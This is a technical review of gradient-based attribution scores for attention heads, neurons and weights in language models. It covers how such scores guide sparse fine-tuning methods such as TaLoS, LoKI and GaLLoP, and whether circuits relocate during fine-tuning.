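They then tested the averaged ranking on two tasks that weren't used to make it. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 points of the accuracy with MathQA's own ranking. This is weaker evidence of transfer if the full model was already close to guessing, since no ranking could then lower accuracy much. The averaged ranking transferred less well to LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, perhaps partly because LAMBADA has no answer options.

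Averaging can also give a low score to a head that is essential for one task. Suppose one head scores 1 on a single task and 0 on the other 13, while another scores 0.1 on all 14. Their averages are 0.07 and 0.10, so pruning by average score would remove the first head before the second. Tasks with larger loss gradients also have more influence on an average of raw scores. Averaging ranks instead would remove this imbalance, but the first head could still rank low.

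The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. None of the 14 involves writing code or translating, so a head that matters only for those could rank near the bottom and be removed without changing any of the test results. Only a score computed without tasks avoids this dependence.

### Subtracting what tasks share

Someone choosing heads to train for one task may want those that matter more for that task than for others, rather than those that matter most on average. *CASS* (2026), a method for merging several models into one, finds such heads by comparing each head's contribution to a task with its average contribution over all tasks. *CASS* reports that the 20% of heads most selective for each task overlap little between many pairs of tasks, and moderately between coding and maths. The low overlap is partly a result of the scoring method, because subtracting the average removes much of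 what the tasks share.

*Math Neurosurgery* (2024) uses a cruder subtraction for individual weights. It lists the weights that score highest on maths, then removes from the list those that also score highly on an unrelated language task. It computes each score by multiplying the size of the weight by the size of its input, which requires no gradients.

A difference between two scores can be small and noisy even when both scores are reliable. Suppose head A scores 1.0 on the task and 0.9 on average, while head B scores 0.20 on the task and 0.05 on average. Subtracting the average ranks B above A, 0.15 to 0.10, although removing A would probably do far more damage. If each score also has an independent error of about 0.1, the difference has an error of about 0.14, which is enough to reverse the order.

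*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a failure of this sort. The paper subtracted each head's score on a matched baseline without reasoning from its score on reasoning. The new ranking differed from the unsubtracted one about as much (0.97 to 1.08 times) as it differed between two halves of the data, so the subtraction hadn't isolated a reliable set of reasoning heads. Protecting the supposedly reasoning-specific components during pruning also worked worse than protecting the generally important ones.

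Ablation can directly test whether the components on a task-specific list are specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) divides the components found for two tasks into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each task, then ablates each set separately. If the exclusive parts are specific to their task, removing them should harm that task more than others.

### Induction heads

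The ranking doesn't explain what the shared heads do, so Bansal and colleagues checked whether they were induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If a passage contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the logit of "Dalloway". It uses the record left by a previous-token head, as in the name-completion circuit, to find a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

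*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In copying, its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens make a good test because the model can't rely on phrases it learned in pretraining.

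For prefix matching in OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues did the following:

1. Choose between 25 and 223 different tokens at random, leaving out the most and least common 4% of the vocabulary.
2. Repeat the sequence four times and run the model on it.
3. For each token from the second repetition onwards, add up the head's attention to the tokens that came right after earlier copies of it.
4. Average over tokens, then over 100 such sequences.

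If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the token after one earlier copy of the current token and 0.5 on the token after another, it scores 0.8 for that position. Copying was measured by feeding a random sequence directly through each head, converting the output to logits, and calculating how strongly these favoured the token with the most attention over the other tokens available to the head.

Few heads had high prefix-matching scores, and all of them were in layer 31 or later. More heads had high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 or later. Prefix matching is also rare in smaller models. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

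To compare these heads with the gradient ranking, Bansal and colleagues added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads and tracked how much of the total remained as they removed the lowest-ranked ones. Much of the total remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%, so the lowest-ranked heads do little prefix matching. Heads important for prompts with solved examples did more prefix matching than heads important for prompts without them. Total copying fell steadily from the start, so even low-ranked heads do some copying.

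They conclude that induction heads contribute to much more than literal repetition. The overlap supports this only weakly. Average accuracy held until about 70% of the heads were removed, by which point prefix matching was already declining steeply, so the model seems able to do without much of it. The correlation between prefix matching and importance also doesn't show that prefix matching makes a head important.

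Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but only correlational evidence for large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the idea in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the solved examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they took each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased.

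The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Induction heads in OPT-66B may therefore look important partly because some of them also encode the task, although nobody has run this test on a model of that size.

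Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on this measure in their larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in pretraining, so a head's role can change during training.

Task-important heads overlap much less with induction heads on other tasks and cut-offs than the OPT-66B results suggest. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching to find task-important heads. The greatest Jaccard overlap between these heads and induction heads was 16.66% in GPT-2 Small and 4.34% in Llama-2-7B.

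### Neurons that separate by type of task

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found far more separation than Bansal and colleagues had. Han's team applied attribution patching to MLP neurons on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

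The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A follow-up experiment replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with values from the alternative prompt and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
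| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Ablating language neurons hardly affects reasoning problems written in English, probably because the prompt pairs cancel out most of what a model needs to read a question, as they did in the name task. The language neurons on these lists are specific to contrasts such as singular and plural. The score for OPT-66B instead compares each head with zero, so it can include processing that every English prompt uses.

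The size of the lists also matters. An overlap of 3.0% means that two lists of equal length share about 6% of their neurons. If every neuron were equally likely to appear, they would share 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. Both experiments therefore found sharing, but a list of the top 30% of heads leaves much more room for it than a list of the top 0.1% of neurons.

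The 14 tasks for OPT-66B are also mostly reading and common-sense questions, and how much tasks share important heads depends on how similar they are. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) found in *Self-Attention Attribution* that BERT relied on roughly the same heads to judge whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another, but on different heads to classify sentiment. They had fine-tuned BERT for these tasks, which may have caused some of the separation.

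Han and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models in their main experiment. They cite earlier work showing that instruction tuning largely preserves circuits, but the only base model they tested was GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. So it remains untested whether a strong base model has the same four-way division.

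The same model can also have some heads that matter across domains of text and others that matter only in some. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) ablated heads while models reproduced memorised text. The important heads overlapped less between domains than within them, and the overlap between domains shrank in larger models, but about 1.4% of the heads in OLMo3 32B were important for every domain.

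*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that a model can rely on different components for the same fact in different tasks. In an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the components for one fact in one task lowered performance on that fact in that task by 29% to 89%. Performance on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by at most 8%. Because the paper searched specifically for components with such narrow effects, its results show that they exist but don't measure how much the tasks share other components.

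### General-purpose heads in translation

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied how four instruction-tuned models translate words that depend on an earlier sentence, such as a German pronoun whose gender depends on the noun it refers to. They used the gradient of a loss with respect to each head's attention weights to estimate whether the head would help more if it attended more to the relevant word. For the highest-scoring combinations of head and word relation, they then raised that attention to 99% and measured accuracy.

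A few heads, which Maka and colleagues call general-purpose, improved accuracy across different target languages, kinds of ambiguity and word relations. The heads that helped with omitted verbs overlapped a lot between target languages, but those that helped with gender overlapped much less. Some heads already attended strongly to the relevant word, yet reducing that attention did not significantly lower accuracy.

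This score comes closer to predicting a head's future use than the OPT-66B score does, because it estimates what the head would add if its attention changed. Maka and colleagues tested this estimate by training the query and key matrices of individual heads in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Forcing head 4 in layer 19 to attend to the relevant word had raised accuracy on German pronouns by 2.84 points, and training it to do so raised accuracy by 2.72. For head 15 in layer 21, forcing had raised accuracy by 3.58 points, but training raised it by only 1.00.

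## Scoring weights without choosing a task

Even an average over many tasks, like the ranking for OPT-66B, depends on the choice of tasks, so some researchers use scores that need no task.

Another reason to score weights without choosing a task is that a base model may fail the task it will later be fine-tuned for. In *GaLLoP*, Choudhary, Sulaıman and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2B on eight sets of commonsense questions that require answers in a fixed form, such as "the correct answer is solution1". Before fine-tuning, the model got only a few percent right, although three of the sets offer two options per question and guessing would get half of those questions right. It was probably failing to answer in the required form. Ablation can hardly lower an accuracy that is already near zero, so it can't show which components matter.

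Some tasks also lack a natural metric. A difference between two logits suits a question with two possible answers, but a good summary of a conversation can take many forms. And whoever scores a base model's weights may not know what others will fine-tune the model to do.

### Four scores that need no labels

The main options are:

- Loss on general text. The text supplies the correct next token at every position, so nobody has to label anything. The score is the average size of activation times gradient, or weight times gradient, over the text.
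- A sum over candidate answers. For each candidate, compute activation times the gradient of that answer's log-probability, take the absolute value, and add up the results. This needs a list of possible answers but not the correct one.
- Divergence from the model's own output. Alter a component and use KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities move from the original ones.
- Fisher information. Run the model on an input x, draw an answer y from its own output probabilities, and square the gradient of that answer's log-probability. The score of a weight θ is the average over inputs and draws:

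F = average of (∂ log p(y given x) / ∂θ)²

All four scores still depend on the sample of inputs. For example, weights that matter only for code will score low on English news. Multiplying the gradient by an activation compares the component with a baseline of zero, and the divergence depends on what replaces the original activation. Fisher information for weights has no such baseline, but it depends on how large the weights are.

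### Signed gradients cancel, squares don't

Averaging the gradient over all possible answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities, always gives zero, so this average cannot score weights when there is no correct answer.

Suppose the model gives one of two answers a probability of p = 0.8, and let z be the difference between their logits. The gradient of the first answer's log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.2, and the gradient for the second is −p = −0.8. The weighted averages of the gradients and of their squares are:

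0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × (−0.8)² = 0.16

The first average is zero at any value of p, and with any number of answers, because probabilities always add up to 1, so a small change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The average square, 0.16, is the Fisher information for z. The Fisher information for a weight is 0.16 times the square of the rate at which z changes with that weight. If the rate is 3, the result is 1.44.

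Taking absolute values also prevents cancellation, but unlike Fisher information, the resulting score doesn't depend on how confident the prediction is. The plain sum of absolute gradients is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and it stays at 1 for any p. Fisher information equals p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.0099 when p = 0.99. A weight can therefore be essential to an answer the model gives high probability and still have very low Fisher information on that prompt, which is another case of saturation.

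Some methods square the gradients for the real labels instead of sampling answers from the model. The results differ most when the model is confidently wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.01, the squared gradient for the real label is 0.99², or about 0.98, roughly a hundred times the Fisher information of 0.0099. Scores based on real labels therefore reflect what training would change, while scores based on the model's own answers measure how sensitive its current output is.

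### The divergence is flat where the model starts

KL divergence has a similar problem. Its gradient with respect to z is the altered probability minus the original one, which is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 before anything has changed. This also ruled out KL divergence for edge attribution patching.

One solution is to take the gradient elsewhere on the path, as EAP-IG does. Lowering z by 1 reduces the first answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.595, for a true divergence of 0.095. Multiplying the gradient at the halfway point by the change in z gives an estimate of 0.092.

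The other solution is a second-order estimate at the starting point. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, give the standard expansion for a small change δ in the weights:

divergence ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

There is no first-order term, and F is now the full table of Fisher information, with an entry for every pair of weights. In the example, the estimate is ½ × 0.16 × 1² = 0.08, somewhat below the true 0.095 because the change is not very small. Most methods keep only the diagonal of F, one number per weight, so they ignore interactions between weights.

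Averaging the absolute gradient over several examples can rank the weights differently from averaging its square, although Iurada and colleagues also suggest that the order would be the same. The two orders do match for a single example. But if one weight has gradients of 1 and 1 on two examples and another has 0 and 1.9, the first has the larger average absolute gradient (1 against 0.95), while the second has the larger average square (1.8 against 1).

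### The size of the weights

Fisher information estimates the effect of changing each weight by the same small amount. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its full value, so by the same expansion the estimated effect is ½θ²F, where θ is the weight and F is its Fisher information. Removing a large weight can therefore do more damage than removing a small one with higher Fisher information.

Whether a score multiplies or divides the gradient by the weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose weight A is 0.1 and has a gradient of 0.5, while weight B is 0.01 and has a gradient of 0.2. Multiplying ranks A higher (0.05 against 0.002), while dividing ranks B higher (20 against 5).

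| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Gradient divided by weight | 5 | 20 |

Some of these differences can be arbitrary. Multiplying an attention head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. But the gradients for the output matrix become 10 times as large, their squares and their ratio to the weights become 100 times as large, and only weight times gradient stays the same.

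Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight by −θ · ∂L/∂θ, the linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. In models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, they set the weights with the most extreme scores to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in every two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the coding, maths and commonsense tests. With 8,000 weights set to zero, Qwen3-4B answered a maths problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. It still answered that problem correctly when the same number of weights were chosen by gradient alone or by size alone.

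The sign of the score poorly predicted the effect of removing weights. A negative score means that removing the weight should lower the loss, but removing the weights with the most negative scores also made the models collapse. The theory behind the score applies to small relative changes, such as 1%, but removal is a 100% change, and the effects of removing thousands of weights at once can interact.

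These scores used the loss on each benchmark, so they weren't task-independent. But most of the selected weights were in the last layers whatever the task, and removing them damaged the model's ability to produce coherent text. The model seems to need these weights for writing in general, so a fall in maths accuracy after their removal is weak evidence that they do maths.

### Training the least sensitive weights

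Iurada and colleagues use Fisher information to find weights that are safe to change. Their method, TaLoS, is designed for task arithmetic, which combines copies of a model fine-tuned on different tasks into one model that can do all of them. To do this, people subtract the original weights from each copy and add the differences together. The combined model performs poorly if training on one task changes the model's output on the others.

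TaLoS works as follows:

1. Run the model on inputs from the new task and draw an answer to each from the model's own probabilities.
2. Add up the squared gradients and exclude the weights with the highest totals from training.
3. Repeat, typically for four rounds, until only 1% to 10% of the weights remain.
4. Train those weights on the real labels and freeze the rest.

The score needs no labels, but it uses the new task's inputs. Iurada and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the least sensitive weights are largely the same for every task. They tested this by removing the 10% of weights with the lowest scores on one task and measuring accuracy on the others. In T5, a family of pretrained language models, accuracy stayed between 92% and 105% of its original value.

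For language, this is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the seven tasks have two possible answers, and the untrained T5 models averaged only 52% to 56%, so many of their accuracies had little room to fall. The sets of weights for different tasks also overlapped only partly. In T5-Small, the sets for two tasks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.3 to 0.5 (roughly half to two-thirds of their weights), compared with about 0.05 for random sets. The overlap was greater in larger models.

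TaLoS nevertheless did well at combining tasks. With T5-Large, its combined model averaged 79.07% over the seven tasks, compared with 75.37% when all weights were trainable and 75.84% for LoTA, which uses a short trial fine-tuning to pick task-specific weights. The combined TaLoS model also kept 90.6% of the accuracy that the separately fine-tuned copies had on their own tasks, compared with 85.3% for full fine-tuning and 88.1% for LoTA.

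Protecting the other tasks can limit how much accuracy improves on the new one. On two of the seven tasks, full fine-tuning raised T5-Small's accuracy by 23% and 51% relative to the original model, but TaLoS raised it by only 2% and 21%. Iurada and colleagues report that the loss in single-task accuracy becomes negligible in larger models.

TaLoS chose mostly query and key weights. Attribution patching often underestimates the effect of queries and keys when attention is saturated, and saturation may also give some of the chosen weights low Fisher information even though the model uses them. Small changes to such weights are still safe, which is what TaLoS requires.

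### Training weights that contribute little to general knowledge

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) also trains the parts of a model with low scores, but it computes the scores on general knowledge instead of the new task. Researchers can therefore score a model once and reuse the result for any later fine-tuning.

The method scores only the rows of the second matrix in each MLP. Each row determines what the MLP adds to one number in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues ran the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and averaged the gradient of the target logit at seven points between zero and the row's actual output. They call this integrated gradients, but their formula for rows does not multiply by the output, so as written it gives an average sensitivity rather than a contribution. For each question, they recorded the lowest-scoring rows in every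 layer. They then trained the rows recorded most often, taking the same number from each layer.

The experiments used two models that were already instruction-tuned, so the results don't directly describe base models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to call software functions, then tested on six general benchmarks to measure forgetting.

| Method | Function-calling accuracy | Average loss on general benchmarks |
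|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 58.32% | 16.11% |
| DoRA | 58.90% | 4.92% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 58.93% | 1.23% |

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. DoRA is a variant of LoRA. LoKI trained 563 million weights, compared with about 42 million for LoRA and DoRA, so training fewer weights doesn't explain why it forgot less.

The low-scoring rows weren't dispensable either. Setting the highest-scoring 1% of rows to zero lowered average performance by 36.73%, but zeroing the lowest-scoring 1% still lowered it by 11.35%. The longer preprint, *LoKI* (2025), reports that accuracy on school maths problems fell from 84.46% to 15.16% without the highest-scoring rows and to 57.85% without the lowest. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it fell from 65.77% to about 62% in both cases. The score thus separates rows by their importance for some abilities, but hardly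 at all for recalling facts, which is surprising for a method meant to protect knowledge.

Spreading the training over all layers also made a large difference. On a task of rating how relevant a text is to a search query, Wang and colleagues trained 10% of the rows in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in three ways:

| Rows trained | Average loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores within each layer (LoKI) | 8.86% |
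| Lowest scores in the whole model | 30.48% |
| Highest scores in the whole model | 39.04% |

Training the lowest-scoring rows instead of the highest-scoring ones reduced forgetting by 9 points, and balancing the layers reduced it by another 22. The highest and lowest scores cluster in the same layers, so both unbalanced rules concentrate training in a few places. The comparison doesn't include training random rows or the highest-scoring rows within each layer, so it's unclear how much of LoKI's advantage comes from the attribution score. The learning rate may also contribute. On this task, LoKI's forgetting was only 0.46% with 30% of the rows trainable, but that run's learning rate was 0.4 times that of the run with 10% trainable.

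### Large gradients on small weights

GaLLoP uses labels from the new task and favours weights with large gradients, the opposite of TaLoS. Its score is

|∂L/∂θ| / (|θ| + 0.00000001)

where the tiny constant prevents division by zero. A high score means a small weight with a large gradient. Choudhary and colleagues chose this combination because a large gradient promises fast progress on the new task, while changing a small weight should do little harm to the model's existing knowledge.

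The labels prevent the cancellation that occurs with the model's own answers, because many examples can push a weight in the same direction when the model hasn't learned the task. Gradients from different examples can still cancel in one of the paper's two versions of the calculation, which averages them before taking the absolute value.

Experiments with GaLLoP trained between 0.24% and 2.86% of the weights of the base models Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2B on one of eight commonsense datasets, then measured accuracy on all eight. GaLLoP beat SAFT, which selects weights by gradient alone, by roughly 10% on average, both on the training dataset and on the other seven. The experiments used the test set to pick the best of three training checkpoints, which probably inflated every method's accuracy on the training task.

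GaLLoP showed no forgetting, measured as a drop in accuracy on the other datasets below the base model's. For Gemma 2B this is almost guaranteed, because the base model's accuracy was near zero. The datasets also use similar answer formats, so training on one can teach the model how to answer the others. Better accuracy on them may therefore have little to do with preserving what the base model knew.

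A separate experiment seems to support the preference for small weights. When Choudhary and colleagues trained only the smallest weights of Gemma 2B, accuracy reached about 50% to 70% on the training task and 30% to 40% on the others. Training only the largest weights left accuracy at 3% to 4%, no better than without training.

Rounding might explain why that second result is so extreme. Training used mixed precision with BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the numbers near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. With the learning rate used for GaLLoP, a typical step is about 0.00002. If the weights were stored only in BF16, steps that small would be lost to rounding in large weights but would still change small ones. It isn't clear from the paper whether this happened. If it did, it would also put SAFT at a disadvantage, because SAFT selects weights by gradient alone and so includes more large ones.

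### Training the heads that move first

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, choose attention heads for each task by briefly fine-tuning the model. They train all the weights for 20 steps on 100 examples, measure how much each head's query, key and value matrices change, and select the 10% of heads that change most. They then go back to the original model and train only those heads. The full pipeline also uses the heads to select training data, but they report separate results using all the data, which show the effect of choosing heads alone.

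These results are averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them instruction-tuned, and three tasks: maths problems, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions.

| What training could change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.93 |
| A random 10% of heads | 46.64 |
| The selected 10% of heads | 56.22 |
| LoRA matrices | 54.25 |
| All weights | 54.70 |

Training the random heads as a control gave almost two-thirds of the improvement from training all the weights, so a large gain after training a chosen set is not by itself evidence that the choice was good. The selected heads scored almost 10 points higher than the random ones, which is good evidence that the selection helped. Some of that advantage might come from which layers the heads were in, since the random set wasn't described as matching the selected one layer by layer.

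Chen and colleagues' main score comes from a trial fine-tuning, but they also tried one based on gradients in the base model. With 10% of the data and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the gradient score led to 86.55% on maths problems, compared with 87.62% for the trial fine-tuning. With the 32-billion-parameter version, the results were 88.65% and 89.34%. The 7-billion-parameter comparison is hard to use because the results listed for the main method match its averages over three models elsewhere in the paper. In the two larger models, gradients therefore found nearly as good a set of heads, although scoring the largest model took about 30 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the trial fine-tuning.

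### Why opposite rules can both work

TaLoS trains weights with small gradients and GaLLoP trains weights with large ones, yet both beat training all the weights in some of their tests. The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because changing a weight affects the new task differently from everything else the model does.

Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss for one weight, and let F be the weight's Fisher information on text that represents the model's existing abilities. Moving the weight by a small amount δ in the right direction has roughly these effects:

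improvement on the new task ≈ |g| · δ

change in existing behaviour ≈ ½ F · δ²

Suppose weight A has g = 1 and F = 4, while weight B has g = 0.2 and F = 0.01. To improve the new task by 0.1, A must move by 0.1, which changes existing behaviour by 0.02. B must move by 0.5, but this changes existing behaviour by only 0.00125, a sixteenth as much. For a given improvement, the change in existing behaviour is proportional to F/g², so the best weights to train have a high g²/F.

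Each method uses part of this ratio. SAFT selects weights with a high g and does not use F. TaLoS selects weights with a low F, but it estimates F on the new task's inputs and relies on the result holding elsewhere. GaLLoP selects small weights with a high g, using small size as a substitute for a low F. This substitute is rough because rescaling a head's value and output matrices can change the size of its weights without changing what the model does.

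The calculation also shows why training weights with small gradients can teach a model a task. Training algorithms such as AdamW rescale each weight's steps, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. If 100,000 weights with a gradient of 0.001 each move by 0.001, they reduce the loss by about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for ten weights with a gradient of 1 that move equally far.

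Freezing most of the model may protect old abilities under almost any rule for choosing which weights to train. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on general conversations, its MMLU score fell from 74.23% to 56.34% with all weights trainable, but only to 67.45% when they trained selected heads on selected data. They chose those heads for their responsiveness to the new task and did not try to avoid heads that other abilities need. They did not include randomly chosen heads for comparison in this test, so the benefit may come from training so few weights.

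### Whether good tuning locates a computation

When a method for choosing weights succeeds, it shows that changing those weights is useful, but not that the base model uses them to do the task or that ordinary fine-tuning would have changed them.

In *From Parameters to Data*, 20 steps of trial fine-tuning lowered the models' average maths accuracy from about 59% to 18.45%. The heads that moved most during those steps were still a good set to train. Their movement reflected where early gradients pushed hardest, which in this case had little to do with how well the model could solve the problems at that moment.

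TaLoS is an even clearer case, because it freezes the weights to which the model's present output is most sensitive. If the trained model does the task well, it can't be because the score selected the weights on which its original answers most depended. The new ability may also rely heavily on frozen parts. For example, a small change to a query weight can redirect an attention head towards useful information that other, unchanged heads have already computed.

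Looking at which heads changed during training doesn't show whether the right ones were selected either. If only 10% of the heads can change, every change will be in those heads, even if they were chosen at random. A better test would compare the chosen weights with random ones from the same layers and matrices, as studies of circuits sometimes do, by ablating both sets before and after fine-tuning. The comparisons of TaLoS, LoKI, GaLLoP and the selected heads measure how well the tuned model performs and how much it forgets. To test whether a base model's scores predict where a task will be learned, researchers have to leave all the relevant components free to change.

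## How circuits move when Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are fine-tuned

Attribution scores from a base model can guide fine-tuning only if roughly the same components perform the task afterward. Some researchers expect reuse, in which fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms the base model already has. Others expect relocation, in which the task moves to other components and the base model's scores become outdated.

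Prakash and colleagues gave an early statement of the reuse view in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They studied entity tracking, where a model must remember what a text has said about each of several things, and found that fine-tuning mainly strengthened the existing mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues object that such studies fine-tuned on general data or chose tasks the base model could already do. GPT-2, for example, is already almost perfect at the name-completion task, so it hardly needs a new mechanism.

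Chen and colleagues argue for relocation in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with all components free to change and searched for the task's circuit again and again over ten epochs, at 20 points in each. Each component was a single weight matrix from an attention head or an MLP. The training had two aims, to learn a target task and to keep the model's original answers on OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question:

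total loss = loss on the target task + loss on the original OpenBookQA answers

### Circuit distance and circuit stability

Circuit distance measures how much the importance of each edge has changed since the start of training. The effect of an edge is the size of the change in the logits when a researcher patches it, and

distance = sum over all edges of |effect now − effect at the start|

Chen and colleagues rescale the result because some tasks have larger logits than others. They interpret a large distance as migration to other components, but strengthening the same components can also produce one. Suppose a task uses two edges with effects of 0.6 and 0.2. If fine-tuning only reuses these edges and strengthens both by half, to 0.9 and 0.3, the distance is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If it instead relocates part of the first edge's effect to the second, so that both have an effect of 0.4, the distance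 is again 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

Circuit stability measures how consistent the search results are across two runs on the same model. It is the rank correlation between the edge effects found with two random samples, each a fifth of the task's data. Chen and colleagues treat low stability as a sign that the model hasn't formed a consistent mechanism.

Most of these circuits come from Edge Pruning, which doesn't use attribution scores. It gives every edge a mask, a trainable number that controls whether the edge keeps its original signal, and adjusts the masks by gradient descent until a small set of edges reproduces the model's output. Chen and colleagues trained separate masks for the two directions of patching and averaged them, because one direction misses AND pairs and the other misses OR pairs. The results are therefore direct evidence about how circuits change, but only indirect evidence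 about gradient-based attribution scores.

### What changed over ten epochs

The table gives results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001. The model's initial accuracy was above 70% on the first three tasks and below 40% on the last three.

| Target task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
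| Winogrande | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Boolean logic | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Grammatical agreement | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Attention changed more than the MLPs on every one of the six tasks except the "he" or "she" task. Chen and colleagues use that task as their main example of drastic migration in a skill the model had already mastered, with an initial accuracy above 85%, but its attention distance is the smallest of the six. Change did still occur despite mastery. When they trained only on examples the model already got right, the attention distances for the three easier tasks were 0.80 to 1.06.

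The requirement to preserve old answers explains little of the circuits' movement. On a task of continuing repeated patterns, the attention distance was 1.43 with no other task to preserve, 1.45 with one, and 1.85 with ten.

The three tasks with the largest attention distances also have the lowest stability, so some of the distance may come from an unreliable search. On name completion, raising the number of examples from 500 to 100,000 improved attention stability from 0.55 to 0.70 but reduced the distance only from 1.57 to 1.50, which suggests that an unreliable search isn't the main cause.

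The gap between attention and MLPs is harder to interpret. The published formula sums the changes without dividing by the number of edges, and each layer of Mistral-7B has 32 attention heads but only one MLP. If the reported figures follow that formula, attention could have a larger total simply because it has more edges.

### Located components against random ones

In the most important control, which doesn't depend on circuit distance, Chen and colleagues identified the 800 components of Mistral-7B that mattered most for a task before fine-tuning, then trained only those. They compared this with training 800 random components with the same split between attention and MLPs, and with training all the components.

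On arithmetic, training the located components gave better accuracy than training everything, on both the target task and OpenBookQA. But training the random components worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from training fewer components, whichever they are.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the circuit moving during fine-tuning. The base model's circuit contains only some of the components that the task will need, and the procedure freezes the rest. If they are right, larger circuits should help, and they report that located components did beat random ones at 3,000 to 3,500 components. However, that is nearly 80% of the model, so the method is hardly localizing the task at that size.

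The detailed results don't show even this advantage clearly. Across nine sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, arithmetic accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.76 for located components and between 0.72 and 0.75 for random ones. Training 500 components worked about as well as training 4,000, over nine-tenths of the model. If freezing essential components were the obstacle, accuracy should have risen as more of them became trainable. A simpler explanation is that a few hundred components of almost any kind are enough to learn this task. In that case, the control shows that the choice of components made no practical difference, but not that the base model's scores failed to predict where unrestricted training would make changes.

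The experiment also provides little evidence about protecting old abilities, because OpenBookQA accuracy was between 0.24 and 0.27 in all these runs, about what guessing would give with four options. The arithmetic results are also inconsistent. In the main text, accuracy is no higher after training than before, but an appendix lists a gain of 32.57 points for unrestricted training with the same two aims.

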